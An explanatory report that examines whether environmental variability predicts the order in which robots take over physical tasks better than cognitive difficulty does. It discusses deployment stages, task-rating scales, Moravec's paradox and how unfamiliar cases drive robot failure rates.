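# Environmental variability as a predictor of which physical jobs are automated first

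## What it means for physical work to be automated first

Environmental variability is how much the objects, layout, conditions and people a worker meets differ from one performance of a task to the next. Some forecasters think it is the best guide to the order in which robots take over physical work, better than the more obvious guide, cognitive difficulty, which is how much reasoning, judgement and training a task demands of a person, apart from its physical demands. The consulting firm McKinsey gave the idea a wide audience in 2016, and Fortune (2016) covered its research under the heading "Robots aren't great at making beds — yet." According to the World Economic Forum's (2019) summary of the firm's finding, existing machines could easily do physical labour in a predictable place, such as a fast-food restaurant or an assembly line, but cleaning up a messy kindergarten classroom could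 prove harder.

Training time and environmental variability can give different predictions about which physical jobs are automated first. Fitting a hip implant requires milling a cavity in the patient's thigh bone to match the implant's stem. A surgeon trains for about a decade before doing this alone, but the bone is clamped in place, a scan has already shown its shape, and the plan made before the first cut still holds at the last. A ten-year-old can tidy a stranger's bedroom with almost no training, but the clothes, toys, drawers, bed and light differ from room to room and from day to day.

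Robots have milled bone for hip implants since the 1990s, but Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, rated bedroom tidying as validated only in the lab. Ranking the two tasks by cognitive difficulty would predict the opposite order. The best system they found for tidying was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a robot foundation model, meaning a model pretrained on large and varied data and then adapted to control robots in particular tasks. After training on data from around 104 homes, it put clothes in baskets and made beds in other homes, though often not at the first attempt.

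The forecasters' explanation is that the tidying robot's work is almost entirely finding out what is in front of it, which the milling robot never has to do. That sounds right, but one pair of tasks proves very little, and both "automated" and "first" can mean several things.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can check. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Robots take over tasks, and the milling robot took over one step of an operation. The surgeon still decides whether to operate, opens the hip and deals with whatever goes wrong. Much of that decade of training is for those other tasks, so the contrast with the bedroom is somewhat less stark than it first looks.

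Automating a task can fall far short of automating the job. In *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, the Korean reporter 최 (2026) gives an example from a study by the AI company Anthropic: a robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the work, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as the person does. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that when machines take over the neighbouring tasks, the remaining one becomes easier to automate because it tends to move into a more controlled and stable setting with more standardised objects.

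The result of a test like this depends heavily on how tasks are defined. Machines from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, according to Rivière and Denain, who knew of no robot that folds the full range of a household's basic clothing commercially. The task "folding uniform towels" has therefore reached commercial use, while "folding laundry" is still in the lab. Towels are also the least varied part of the work. A forecaster who defines tasks after looking at what robots already do can make variability look like a perfect predictor, so the tasks have to be defined before the deployment record is checked.

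### Scripted, autonomous and remotely operated machines

A scripted machine repeats movements that a programmer fixed in advance. Rivière and Denain give the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without human control. The large majority of industrial robots in use are not autonomous, because they follow scripts or a person steers them.

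The line between scripted and autonomous machines is blurry in practice. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines robots as "autonomous physical machines that sense and act". According to *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, this definition includes automated car washes as well as warehouse arms. It excludes surgical systems that a doctor controls throughout.

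Operating a robot remotely doesn't automate a task, because a person still does the perceiving and deciding, only from further away. Many robots in operating theatres work this way. Demonstration videos can hide the difference. 1X has shown its Neo robot watering plants, apparently not autonomously. Loki Robotics, which has run cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for months, reports that many unusual cases needed a remote operator. A lot of autonomy begins with remote operation, though. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the creator of a set of robot challenges, who says engineers usually train a model on recordings of a person steering the robot through a task hundreds of times.

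This report counts scripted machines as automation, but not remotely operated ones. Scripts only work where little varies, so leaving out scripted machines would exclude the tasks where variability should predict automation best. Epoch AI's ratings do leave them out, which probably makes variability look like a weaker predictor than it is.

### O*NET and exposure indices

Much of the evidence on occupations comes from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes their tasks, abilities and working conditions. Workers and occupational experts supply the ratings, which cover 912 occupations in the August 2026 release, according to O*NET's *What's New?*. But a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database, according to *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026).

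An exposure index is a score for how closely an occupation's tasks or abilities match what a technology can do. For example, in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) had a language model rate how closely each of 16 robot capabilities relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, then weighted the results by how much each occupation relies on each ability. They ask readers to treat the scores as an upper bound on where automation could reach, because the scores leave out readiness, cost and adoption. A high score therefore doesn't show when an occupation will be automated.

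### Five meanings of "first"

Rivière and Denain sort tasks into five deployment stages, which make a convenient ladder:

- Research fragment: robots have shown only pieces of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- Limited lab result: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in the lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
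- Pilot: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or a limited set of operations.
- Production: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the safety and quality standards of the field.

"First" could refer to several points on this ladder, or to something beyond it. The earliest is the first demonstration. Demonstrations arrive quickly and in an odd order because they depend on what researchers find interesting. Physical Intelligence's robot has turned a key in a lockbox and in a door, at about a fifth of human speed. The creator of the challenge had thought this would need a sense of force, which the robot lacked, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. But the robot's success rate across the whole set of challenges averaged around 52%, and its developers did not show it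 opening other locks. Turning keys is an early task if "first" means first demonstration, but it could be a very late one if "first" means commercial use, because a robot that can open two particular locks has little practical use.

Language models have recently sped up the demonstrations. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave frontier models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks and scored them in rooms with new layouts, lighting and details. Each model had five practice episodes per task and carried over only the notes and code it had written. On real machines, language models are still slow and expensive. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes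 and costs about $115 in computation. Playground also counted the tasks on five benchmarks that the leading system gets right in at least four attempts out of five. They made up 25% of all the tasks at the start of a three-month period and 43% at the end. Rivière and Denain published their ratings in February 2026, before that increase, so some of the ratings may already be too low.

The first pilot comes next. For example, wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals in parts of Japan, but only inside small zones. Routine production follows, as with the warehouse robots that unload boxes from containers day after day.

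Another threshold is the point at which a robot costs less than a person. This is a much stricter test than the production stage, which only requires that some buyers find the robot worth having. Anthropic estimates that robots can perform about three-quarters of US physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%. This forecast depends heavily on the price trend. Playground projects a much faster fall in computing costs, which exclude the robot itself, from $115 to about $12 per completed task within a year if the autumn's pace holds.

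A visible loss of employment comes last. Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. But employment is a poor measure of when any single task was automated, because it also responds to trade, demand and demography, and it can grow while machines take over part of the work.

Below, "first" means first into routine production unless a sentence names another stage. Routine production is fairly well documented, and it requires a robot to succeed over thousands of repetitions, without anyone selecting the best attempts. Other definitions would change the ranking. Ranking by demonstration would favor tasks that make good videos, and would probably weaken the case for variability as a predictor, because a laboratory can keep conditions constant during filming. Ranking by cost would bring in wages, so a badly paid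 task could come last however simple it is to automate. Ranking by employment would put welding well down the list, although it was one of the first tasks factories gave to robots.

### The claim under test

The claim is this: among physical tasks, lower environmental variability goes with earlier routine production, and does so more reliably than lower cognitive difficulty.

The claim that environmental variability predicts the order of automation could fail if variability has no useful relation to that order, or if cognitive difficulty predicts it at least as well. One simple test is to count the share of task pairs, excluding ties, that each predictor puts in the right order. This share is called concordance, and random guessing would score about 50%. Because the claim concerns only order, it could be true even if every published date for the arrival of household robots were wrong.

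Many tasks don't help us choose between the two predictors. Stacking identical boxes at the end of a production line is low on both scales, and treating casualties at a road accident is high on both, so both predict that box stacking will be automated first. The informative tasks are high on one scale and low on the other, like bone milling and bedroom tidying.

Some pairs of jobs count against the claim. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain placed food delivery at the pilot stage and sorting parcels on a conveyor belt one stage earlier, in the lab. A city pavement, with its pedestrians, dogs and roadworks, surely varies more than a conveyor belt. So something other than variability affects which jobs are automated first, at least some of the time, and there are several candidates.

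One factor is the need for precise contact. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This would explain why the delivery robot is ahead of the parcel sorter.

Another explanation is that people may first automate tasks in which a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. Neither explanation fits the hip operation well, because robots entered it early even though a cutting tool works against living bone and a slip injures the patient.

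A third rival predictor is whether the workplace can be rebuilt around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items from storage pods in a zone without people, and the surgeon's clamp does something similar on a smaller scale. This rival is the hardest to separate from the claim about variability, because rebuilding a workplace mostly means removing its variation. But a forecaster would then need to ask how much the variation in a task's surroundings could be reduced, and at what price, rather than how much they vary today.

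Finally, which jobs are automated first may depend in large part on wages, the price of machines and the number of identical tasks over which a buyer can spread the cost. An expensive robot can be worth buying for hip operations, but so far not for tidying bedrooms.

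## Measuring variation in the environment and difficulty of thought

To test the claim, a forecaster has to score every task separately for environmental variability and cognitive difficulty, without looking at what robots already do. Both are hard to score. Variability has several parts, and scores for it tend to include contact, time pressure and danger by mistake. Measures of cognitive difficulty are better established, but most describe occupations rather than tasks, and switching between measures can reverse how tasks rank.

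### The parts of variability

The most obvious part of environmental variation is the objects a robot handles. Layout is where things stand, including walls, furniture and clutter. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles from the same storage pods, so its objects vary a lot but its layout hardly changes. Conditions include light, weather, temperature and how slippery the floor is. People, animals and vehicles are a separate part because they move while the robot is working, and some of them react to it.

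Some of this variation matters much more to a robot than the rest. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 ways in which a task can differ from the version a robot trained on, using the example of putting a carrot on a plate. A table of a different colour changes only what the robot sees, while a higher table or a fatter carrot changes what it has to do. The robot can't see some differences, such as an object's weight or a surface's friction. Nine of the 22 concern only the instruction, such as a request to put the carrot in the sink instead.

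None of the 22 concerns people or anything else that moves by itself. This is partly because, by definition, a change in what the robot sees counts only if the scene looks different at the start of the task, which excludes a dog that wanders in halfway through. LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of 10,030 simulated task variants, also leaves out people and other moving things. According to *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026), its variants differ in object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction, light, background texture and sensor noise. These tools are therefore weakest at measuring independent movement, which is probably the variation that matters most on a pavement or in a hospital corridor.

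A checklist that gave one point to each source of variation would also get the weights wrong. In the simulations of *RoboLab* (2026), robot control models succeeded 90% to 100% of the time while the experimenters changed the shadows and the light's colour and varied its brightness 500-fold. Success depended far more on whether the robot's wrist camera stayed close to its usual position, which isn't a feature of the environment.

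Variation within one site also differs from variation between sites. A hospital delivery robot meets different people every hour, but the corridors don't change, so its makers can map them once. A bedroom robot can't rely on a map, because the next customer has a different bedroom. It needs transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks it didn't meet in training. Rivière and Denain found that most robots that move around large buildings work in fixed, mapped ones, and that hardly anyone has tested them in new ones.

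Changes within a site may be harder for a robot than a move to a new one. Rivière and Denain suspect that moving to an unfamiliar kitchen may be easier for a robot than coping with a nearly full dishwasher or a different amount of food on the plates, both of which can occur in one kitchen in the same week. If each patient counts as a site, the hip operation varies a lot between sites, because every patient's thigh bone is different. But the scan records the difference before the robot starts, and the clamp prevents further variation.

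### Contact, time pressure and danger

In a contact task, the robot must grip, insert, cut or assemble objects, so small errors in position or force cause failure. Many, but not all, varied tasks are also contact tasks.

Surveying a pipe or the seabed in open water takes place in one of the least controlled work environments. Rivière and Denain required a depth of at least 50 metres and an uncontrolled environment for this task, and still rated it as in production. One vehicle that does this, the $45,000 Hydrus, films at depths of up to 300 metres and doesn't have to touch anything.

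The inside of a desktop computer is close to the opposite, a standard object with its components already in place and sockets that match the plugs. Yet when Rivière and Denain assessed the task of cabling one, no robot had attempted the full job. They rated it a limited lab result, three stages behind the seabed survey. Robots had plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel, and one system had fitted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. Working inside the case is harder because the cables bend and there is little room to see or move.

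Variability alone would predict that the cabling would be automated first, so this pair counts against the claim, but only if forecasters score variability and contact separately. A forecaster who treated the cramped case as a "difficult environment" would remove the counterexample by definition. Contact isn't an absolute barrier to automation. The battery maker CATL has deployed humanoid robots that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and it reports that they work with 99% reliability and at human speed.

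Time pressure is another separate factor. City streets and unfamiliar bedrooms both differ every time, but a tidying robot can stop to work out what to do next, while a self-driving car in moving traffic usually can't.

Danger can mean harm to the worker or harm from a mistake. Danger to the worker is often a reason to send a machine, as with the drones that inspect boilers and mine shafts. The effect of serious mistakes is harder to predict. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) rated US work tasks on the consequences of failure and found that the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with how hard it is to deploy a machine physically. They dropped the rating, partly because high stakes could either slow adoption or speed it up. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, high stakes are a reason to adopt it sooner.

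### Existing measures of variability

Engineers of self-driving cars describe variability by specifying the conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, in which a system is designed to work. Standards for driving automation, above all SAE International's J3016, call this set of conditions the operational design domain. Other robots have such domains too, even if they are not called that. Restaurant delivery robots, for example, keep to small zones.

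An operational design domain describes the variation a machine's makers accept, not all the variation in the task. Two companies can define very different domains for the same street, and there is no common unit for combining rain and speed. We therefore can't use these domains to rank tasks by variability, but they are useful for checking what a deployment covers. For example, delivering food anywhere in a city is a much bigger achievement than delivering it in one district on dry days.

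O*NET's working-condition items record how often a job involves conditions such as outdoor weather, extreme temperatures, bad lighting or cramped spaces. They measure exposure rather than variation. A cold-store worker, for example, is exposed to extreme cold all day, but the cold is the same every day. Each rating also covers a whole occupation, so a farmer's bookkeeping gets the same weather rating as the farmer's field work. The item long titled "Structured versus Unstructured Work" measures how far workers set their own tasks and priorities, not how much their surroundings vary.

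Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga came closer, because they rated tasks rather than occupations. They split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller units. For example, "diagnose and repair heating systems" became a diagnosis, which can be entirely digital, and a repair, which requires manual work. Language models from three companies then rated each unit. When the ratings differed, each model read the others' reasoning and rated the unit again, and the majority rating was final. Three runs of the whole process on a sample of 420 tasks agreed on about 89% of the ratings for the physical scale, which goes from D0 to D4.

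| Level | Kind of task | Boundary test |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Purely digital | "Can this be done entirely on a computer?" |
| D1 | Sensing or moving about | Does it involve perceiving or crossing a place without touching particular objects? |
| D2 | Structured manipulation | "Could the workspace be fully engineered?" |
| D3 | Unstructured manipulation | "Could you pause for 5 seconds without consequence?" |
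| D4 | Perceiving, moving and handling at once, in real time | "Would a 5-second pause cause failure?" |

Only the step from D2 to D3 concerns variability. The step from D1 to D2 concerns contact, and the step from D3 to D4 concerns time pressure. The open-water survey is therefore at D1 and the computer cabling at D2, although the survey is more variable. The cabling could count as D3, because D3's description includes deformable materials as well as natural settings.

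City driving is the clearest example of a task that fits several levels. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put it at D3 and call Waymo's robotaxis the one dominant commercial success at that level. But a driver doesn't handle anything outside the car, which fits D1, and a five-second pause at speed would be disastrous, which fits D4.

These choices are reasonable because the researchers set out to measure how hard it is to deploy a machine. They ordered the levels using robotics research on which kinds of contact are difficult for machines. The scale therefore can't test the variability claim, because its levels already partly reflect what is hard to automate. The ratings had a similar problem. The companies' strongest models put more tasks at D3 or above than the cheaper ones did, apparently because their ratings were influenced by what robots can currently do. The researchers therefore used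 the cheaper models' ratings.

### A three-level scale

The comparisons below use a cruder scale, which leaves out contact, time pressure and danger:

- Level 1: somebody has arranged the workspace around the robot, as in a welding cell or a hip operation with a clamped bone.
- Level 2: the robot deals with a fixed workplace or a standard object made for people, such as a conveyor belt or a desktop computer.
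- Level 3: the surroundings differ each time or nobody controls them, as in strangers' bedrooms, city streets and the open sea.

McKinsey's division of physical work into predictable and unpredictable is roughly this scale with two levels instead of three.

The scale loses a lot of detail. Level 1 includes both Vulcan, which handles a jumble of products, and an arm that welds a single joint. Some cases are borderline, such as a mapped hospital corridor where people move around in a fixed building. Ties are also common. If tasks were spread evenly over the three levels, about a third of all pairs would tie and drop out of the concordance.

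A more serious problem with level 1 is that a workspace is arranged around a robot only after someone has decided to automate. The milling robot needs a rigid clamp and a digital cutting plan, but a surgeon who prepares the bone by hand doesn't. The task's low score is therefore partly a result of automation and can't fully explain why the task was automated. One check is to score such tasks as they were before the robot was introduced. Another is to merge levels 1 and 2 and see whether the result holds.

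### Cognitive difficulty

Years of training are easy to count, but they describe a person rather than a task. A surgeon's decade of training also develops manual skill, which cognitive difficulty excludes by definition. Required education doesn't distinguish between tasks either. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the preparation they need, so every task a surgeon performs gets the same score. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga warned their raters about this halo effect. A surgeon who dictates notes after an operation is only transcribing from memory, and a lawyer who asks a court for more time is filling in a standard form.

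Their own cognitive scale, C0 to C4, is based on how much a manual could help. At C0 nobody needs one because what to do is obvious. At C1 someone could write a complete one. At C2 a manual can give guidelines, but the worker has to use judgement, and two workers may produce different but equally good results. At C3 the only guidance a manual can give is to consult a specialist, and at C4 the worker is writing the manual.

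The boundaries between these levels are blurry. The paper defines C0 as self-evident work, but the notes to its results describe it slightly differently, as looking things up and copying them. The choice between C1 and C2 accounted for 47% of the raters' disputes on this scale.

Here are five physical tasks rated on both of the paper's scales and on the three-level scale. The D3 rating for driving comes from the paper, and the other C and D levels come from applying its boundary tests.

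| Task | Variability | Physical scale | Cognitive scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling a hip cavity to a finished plan | 1 | D2 | C1 |
| Cabling a desktop computer | 2 | D2 or D3 | C1 |
| Surveying the seabed in open water | 3 | D1 | C1 |
| Driving a passenger across a city | 3 | D3 | C2 |
| Tidying a stranger's bedroom | 3 | D3 | C0 or C2 |

The bedroom has two cognitive scores because the tests give different results. A ten-year-old needs no manual, which suggests C0, but two people would put the toys in different drawers and both be right, which suggests C2. The score for the hip operation depends on whether the task includes planning. Cutting to a finished plan is procedural, but choosing the implant and planning the cut require a specialist, so including them would make the task C3.

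This weakens the evidence for variability from the opening pair of tasks. The hip operation is much harder than tidying when measured by years of training, but milling might be easier than tidying when measured by the manual tests. In that case, cognitive difficulty would also correctly predict which of the two was automated first.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also estimated how US labour time divides among the levels, by combining employment figures with the time that workers in each occupation spend on each task. Purely digital work takes up 48.9% of it. The rest falls as follows, in percentages of all labour time:

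| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| C1 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| C2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| C3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 14.8 | 16.2 | 19.5 | 0.6 |

Hands-on work (D2 to D4) takes 36.3% of labour time, and about four-fifths of it is at C0 or C1. By this measure most manual work needs little reasoning, so cognitive difficulty can do little to predict which parts of it robots take over first. Environmental variability can at least divide this low-reasoning work, which is split almost evenly between structured settings (14.7% of labour time) and unstructured ones (14.5%).

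Simple unstructured work (the paper's example is sorting recycling by hand) is common. But structured hands-on work that needs judgement, at C2 or above, makes up just 1.5% of labour time, so a random sample of tasks would contain very few of the pairs that can separate the effects of environmental variability and difficulty of thought.

### Moravec's paradox

Many AI researchers expect tasks that take people more thought to be automated sooner. The idea goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old at perception and movement would be very hard or impossible. He argued that people are superb at seeing and moving, and don't notice the effort, because natural selection has worked on these abilities for up to a billion years, and on abstract thought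 for perhaps less than 100,000. In his essay *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that average computers were about level with people in narrow reasoning such as chess, but a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

In January 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox. A test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plot the two ratings against each other. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that researchers consider only the tasks that interest them. Measuring an image's brightness and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and machines, so nobody discusses them. Predicting hit songs is hard for both, so few serious researchers work on it. This leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ.

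A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people does not predict difficulty for machines. Discarding the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the correlation falls from 0 to −1.

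The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same argument and names repetitive labour as something that is easy for both humans and machines. These tasks are very common in physical work, and include every weld that a factory arm repeats. The same objection applies to Rivière and Denain's ratings. They left out scripted machines, which removes many tasks that are easy for both. They also chose tasks partly because enough demonstrations or deployments existed to judge, which removes tasks that robots haven't attempted.

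The best reply to Narayanan is Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written at Epoch AI before Narayanan's essay. Erdil claimed only that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are weakly correlated at best, and proposed a way to predict which tasks will be easy for machines. He argued that evolution has optimized old and vital skills so much that people differ little in them, so a large gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, indicates a skill that evolution has barely optimized. Machines should master those skills sooner. On this basis he forecast early automation for the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and parts of management, and late automation for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

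A forecast made in advance can't be affected by the selection that Narayanan describes, and the part about mathematics has held up well. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, when it came out in November 2024, and 50% of its first three tiers by March 2026.

Nobody seems to have tested the rule systematically. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors, including Erdil's measure of how much people's performance varies. Construction, agriculture and maintenance scored as least exposed. But Schaal compared the scores with other exposure indices, not with what machines had taken over.

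Erdil's rule also separates desk work from manual work better than it ranks manual jobs. Nearly all manual work relies on old, highly refined skills, so the rule does little to explain why robots should mill bone before they make beds. A commenter under the forum post suggests that difficulty has many separate scales, and that within any one of them, the order of difficulty may be nearly the same for people and machines. If that is true of manual work, cognitive difficulty could predict the order of automation fairly well.

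These views imply different results in a concordance test. If tasks that are hard for people were easy for machines, ranking physical tasks from least to most cognitively difficult would predict the order of automation correctly for far fewer than half of the pairs. That would also count against the variability claim, because a forecaster could reverse the ranking to get a good predictor. A score near 50% would mean that cognitive difficulty doesn't predict the order in either direction.

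Narayanan suggests that much depends on whether a domain is closed, like chess with its complete set of rules, or open. This distinction is close to environmental variability, applied to thinking as well as physical work. Moravec had noticed something similar in *The Universal Robot*, which describes how a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

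A fair sample would start from a list of tasks compiled for another purpose. The testers would draw at random from each combination of high or low variability and high or low cognitive difficulty, oversampling the rare combinations. They would keep the dull tasks that scripted machines have done for decades and the tasks that no robot has tried. People who know nothing about robots would score the task descriptions for variability and difficulty, and a separate group would look up each task's deployment stage.

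O*NET is the obvious list of tasks to use, but it covers only paid work, and its descriptions go out of date. Photographers' tasks, for example, still include developing film. O*NET also lists what people do now, so it will tend to leave out tasks that machines have taken over completely, which are among the first that were automated.

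## Why variation makes robots fail

A robot fails in situations its developers didn't prepare it for. Developers can script every movement in advance, write code that calculates movements from sensor readings, or train a model on examples. A script handles almost no variation, code handles the kinds its programmer foresaw, and a trained model handles situations close enough to its examples.

### From scripts to learned policies

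A scripted arm moves through a stored list of positions, and in the simplest case it has no sensor to locate the part. It succeeds only if the part is close to where the programmer expected. Suppose the gripper can still close on a part that is up to 2 mm off in either direction along one axis. If the parts' positions follow a bell curve centered on the expected position, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, the arm misses about one part in 16,000. If the standard deviation grows to 2 mm, the arm misses about one in three, though a person doing the same job would hardly notice the difference.

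One remedy is to hold the part still. Another is to add a camera and write code that finds the part and calculates the movement. The code can handle a part that has shifted, but not one it doesn't recognise. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a study for Toloka, which sells AI training data, compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. On a hard test of selecting objects, conventional control code succeeded 30% of the time, while OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time by steering the robot from camera images. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test, so making much better decisions helped little while the movements stayed fixed.

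Most robots that handle varied objects now run on a learned policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The policy is trained on recordings of a person steering the robot and learns which movements tend to follow which images. If the recordings show parts lying in many places, the policy can cope with a shifted part without a rule written for that case. Rivière and Denain mention that Google DeepMind's robots kept working through physical disturbances that would disrupt a robot following a fixed script.

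Training constrains the policy only near the recorded examples. In a very different scene, the policy still outputs a movement, which may be wrong. Physical Intelligence's robot, which opened a lockbox and a door, turned its key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that the company had trained it on those particular locks. If so, the policy worked much like a script and would probably fail on a lock mounted at a different angle.

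Small errors can also lead to more errors, because a robot's training recordings mostly show a task going well. A slip leaves the gripper in a position that few recordings cover, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose a task takes 100 movements and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong. A robot that always recovers at once makes 0.1 bad movements per attempt on average, while one that never recovers makes about 5, because every movement after the first slip is also bad. Developers can reduce this problem by also recording people correcting mistakes.

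In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, explains that someone climbing stairs or picking up a bottle uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement, whereas a robot skipping along a pavement interacts only with the ground. He concludes that robots are good at complex tasks in controlled environments. But his examples are only partly evidence about variation, because they also differ in the contact they involve. Picking up a bottle requires correction even if the bottle stands in the same place every day.

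### The arithmetic of unfamiliar cases

Suppose a robot succeeds 99% of the time on familiar cases and 60% of the time on new ones. If 1% of cases are new, the robot fails about 14 times in 1,000 operations, with about 10 failures among the 990 familiar cases and 4 among the 10 new ones. If 20% of cases are new, the same robot doing the same task fails 88 times, about six times as often, with 8 failures among the 800 familiar cases and 80 among the 200 new ones. New cases cause more than half of all failures once they exceed about 2.4% of the work.

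The best way to improve the robot also depends on how often it meets new cases. If 1% of cases are new, raising its success on familiar cases from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures per 1,000 cases from 14 to 5, while raising its success on new cases from 60% to 90% cuts them only to 11. If 20% of cases are new, the first improvement cuts failures from 88 to 81, and the second cuts them to 28. A near-perfect demonstration in a familiar room is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot will do in a varied job.

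If a robot fails on a share *f* of familiar cases and *g* of new ones, and new cases make up a share *n* of the work, its overall failure rate is (1 − *n*)*f* + *ng*. A buyer who tolerates failure rates up to *T* can therefore use the robot only where *n* is at most (*T* − *f*)/(*g* − *f*). The table gives this limit for a robot that succeeds on 99.9% of familiar cases.

| Success on new cases | Largest share of new cases if the buyer tolerates 1% failures | If the buyer tolerates 10% failures |
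|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3% | 25% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 18% | 100% |

The amount of variation a robot can face and still be acceptable depends as much on the failure rate its buyer will tolerate as on how well its skills transfer to new cases. If tasks differed only in their share of new cases, robots would take over the least varied ones first as transfer improved, which is the simplest argument for using variability as a predictor. But buyers tolerate more failures in some tasks than in others. A robot that puts 10% of socks in the wrong drawer may be acceptable, and could enter a home before a more reliable robot enters a less varied workplace where mistakes are expensive.

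Long tasks make this worse because every step has to succeed. A task with 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). If 1% of cases are new, the success rate falls to 98.6% per step and 76% for the whole task. If 20% are new, it falls to 91.2% per step and 16% for the whole task.

That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but unfamiliar cases tend to occur together. In an unfamiliar home, most of the steps are unfamiliar. If one home in five is entirely new to the robot and the other four are entirely familiar, it finishes all 20 steps about 82% of the time in the familiar homes and less than once in 25,000 attempts in the new one. The average success rate is then about 65%, much higher than 16%, but the robot almost never finishes for one customer in five.

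Retrying helps if the robot notices that it has failed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, allowing one retry per step raises that to 99.99%, and a 20-step task then succeeds 99.8% of the time. A step that succeeds 60% of the time reaches only 84% with a retry, so a task with 20 of them succeeds about 3% of the time. Even 3% is optimistic, because whatever made the first attempt fail is still there for the second. Some tasks don't allow retries. Rivière and Denain give the example of cooking, where the timing makes errors impossible to undo.

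### How transfer grows with training environments

In 2024, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* measured how well policies trained on human demonstrations handled new objects, new environments, or both. The researchers scored each policy on a scale with a maximum of 1. The gap between the score and 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training environments, objects, or environment-object pairs, which means that each doubling of that number cut the gap by about the same proportion. With an exponent of −0.5, for example, halving the gap takes four times as many environments, and raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a hundred times as many.

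"Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" reports no clear power law between the number of demonstrations and a robot's performance when the environments and objects stayed the same. Recording more demonstrations in the same kitchen adds much less than recording them in a different one. For arranging a computer mouse, the paper predicted that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would require 1,191 training pairs, each made up of one environment and one object.

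That number is an extrapolation from a curve with six data points. The researchers considered adding a floor to the curve, meaning an error that no amount of data removes, but decided that six points didn't justify the extra parameter. Six points can't rule out a floor either. If the true floor were 2%, the score couldn't reach 0.99 however many kitchens the team recorded.

Still, as a rough guide, the prediction implies that a robot for any customer's desk might need data from more than a thousand environments, while a robot in a fixed cell needs data from one. At one day per pair, collecting that data would take one person about five years, which a well-funded company could easily afford. On this view, variation adds a large one-off cost to automating a task, which the company can spread over all later customers. But the prediction covers a single task with a rigid object, and tidying a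 bedroom involves dozens of tasks, some with soft objects.

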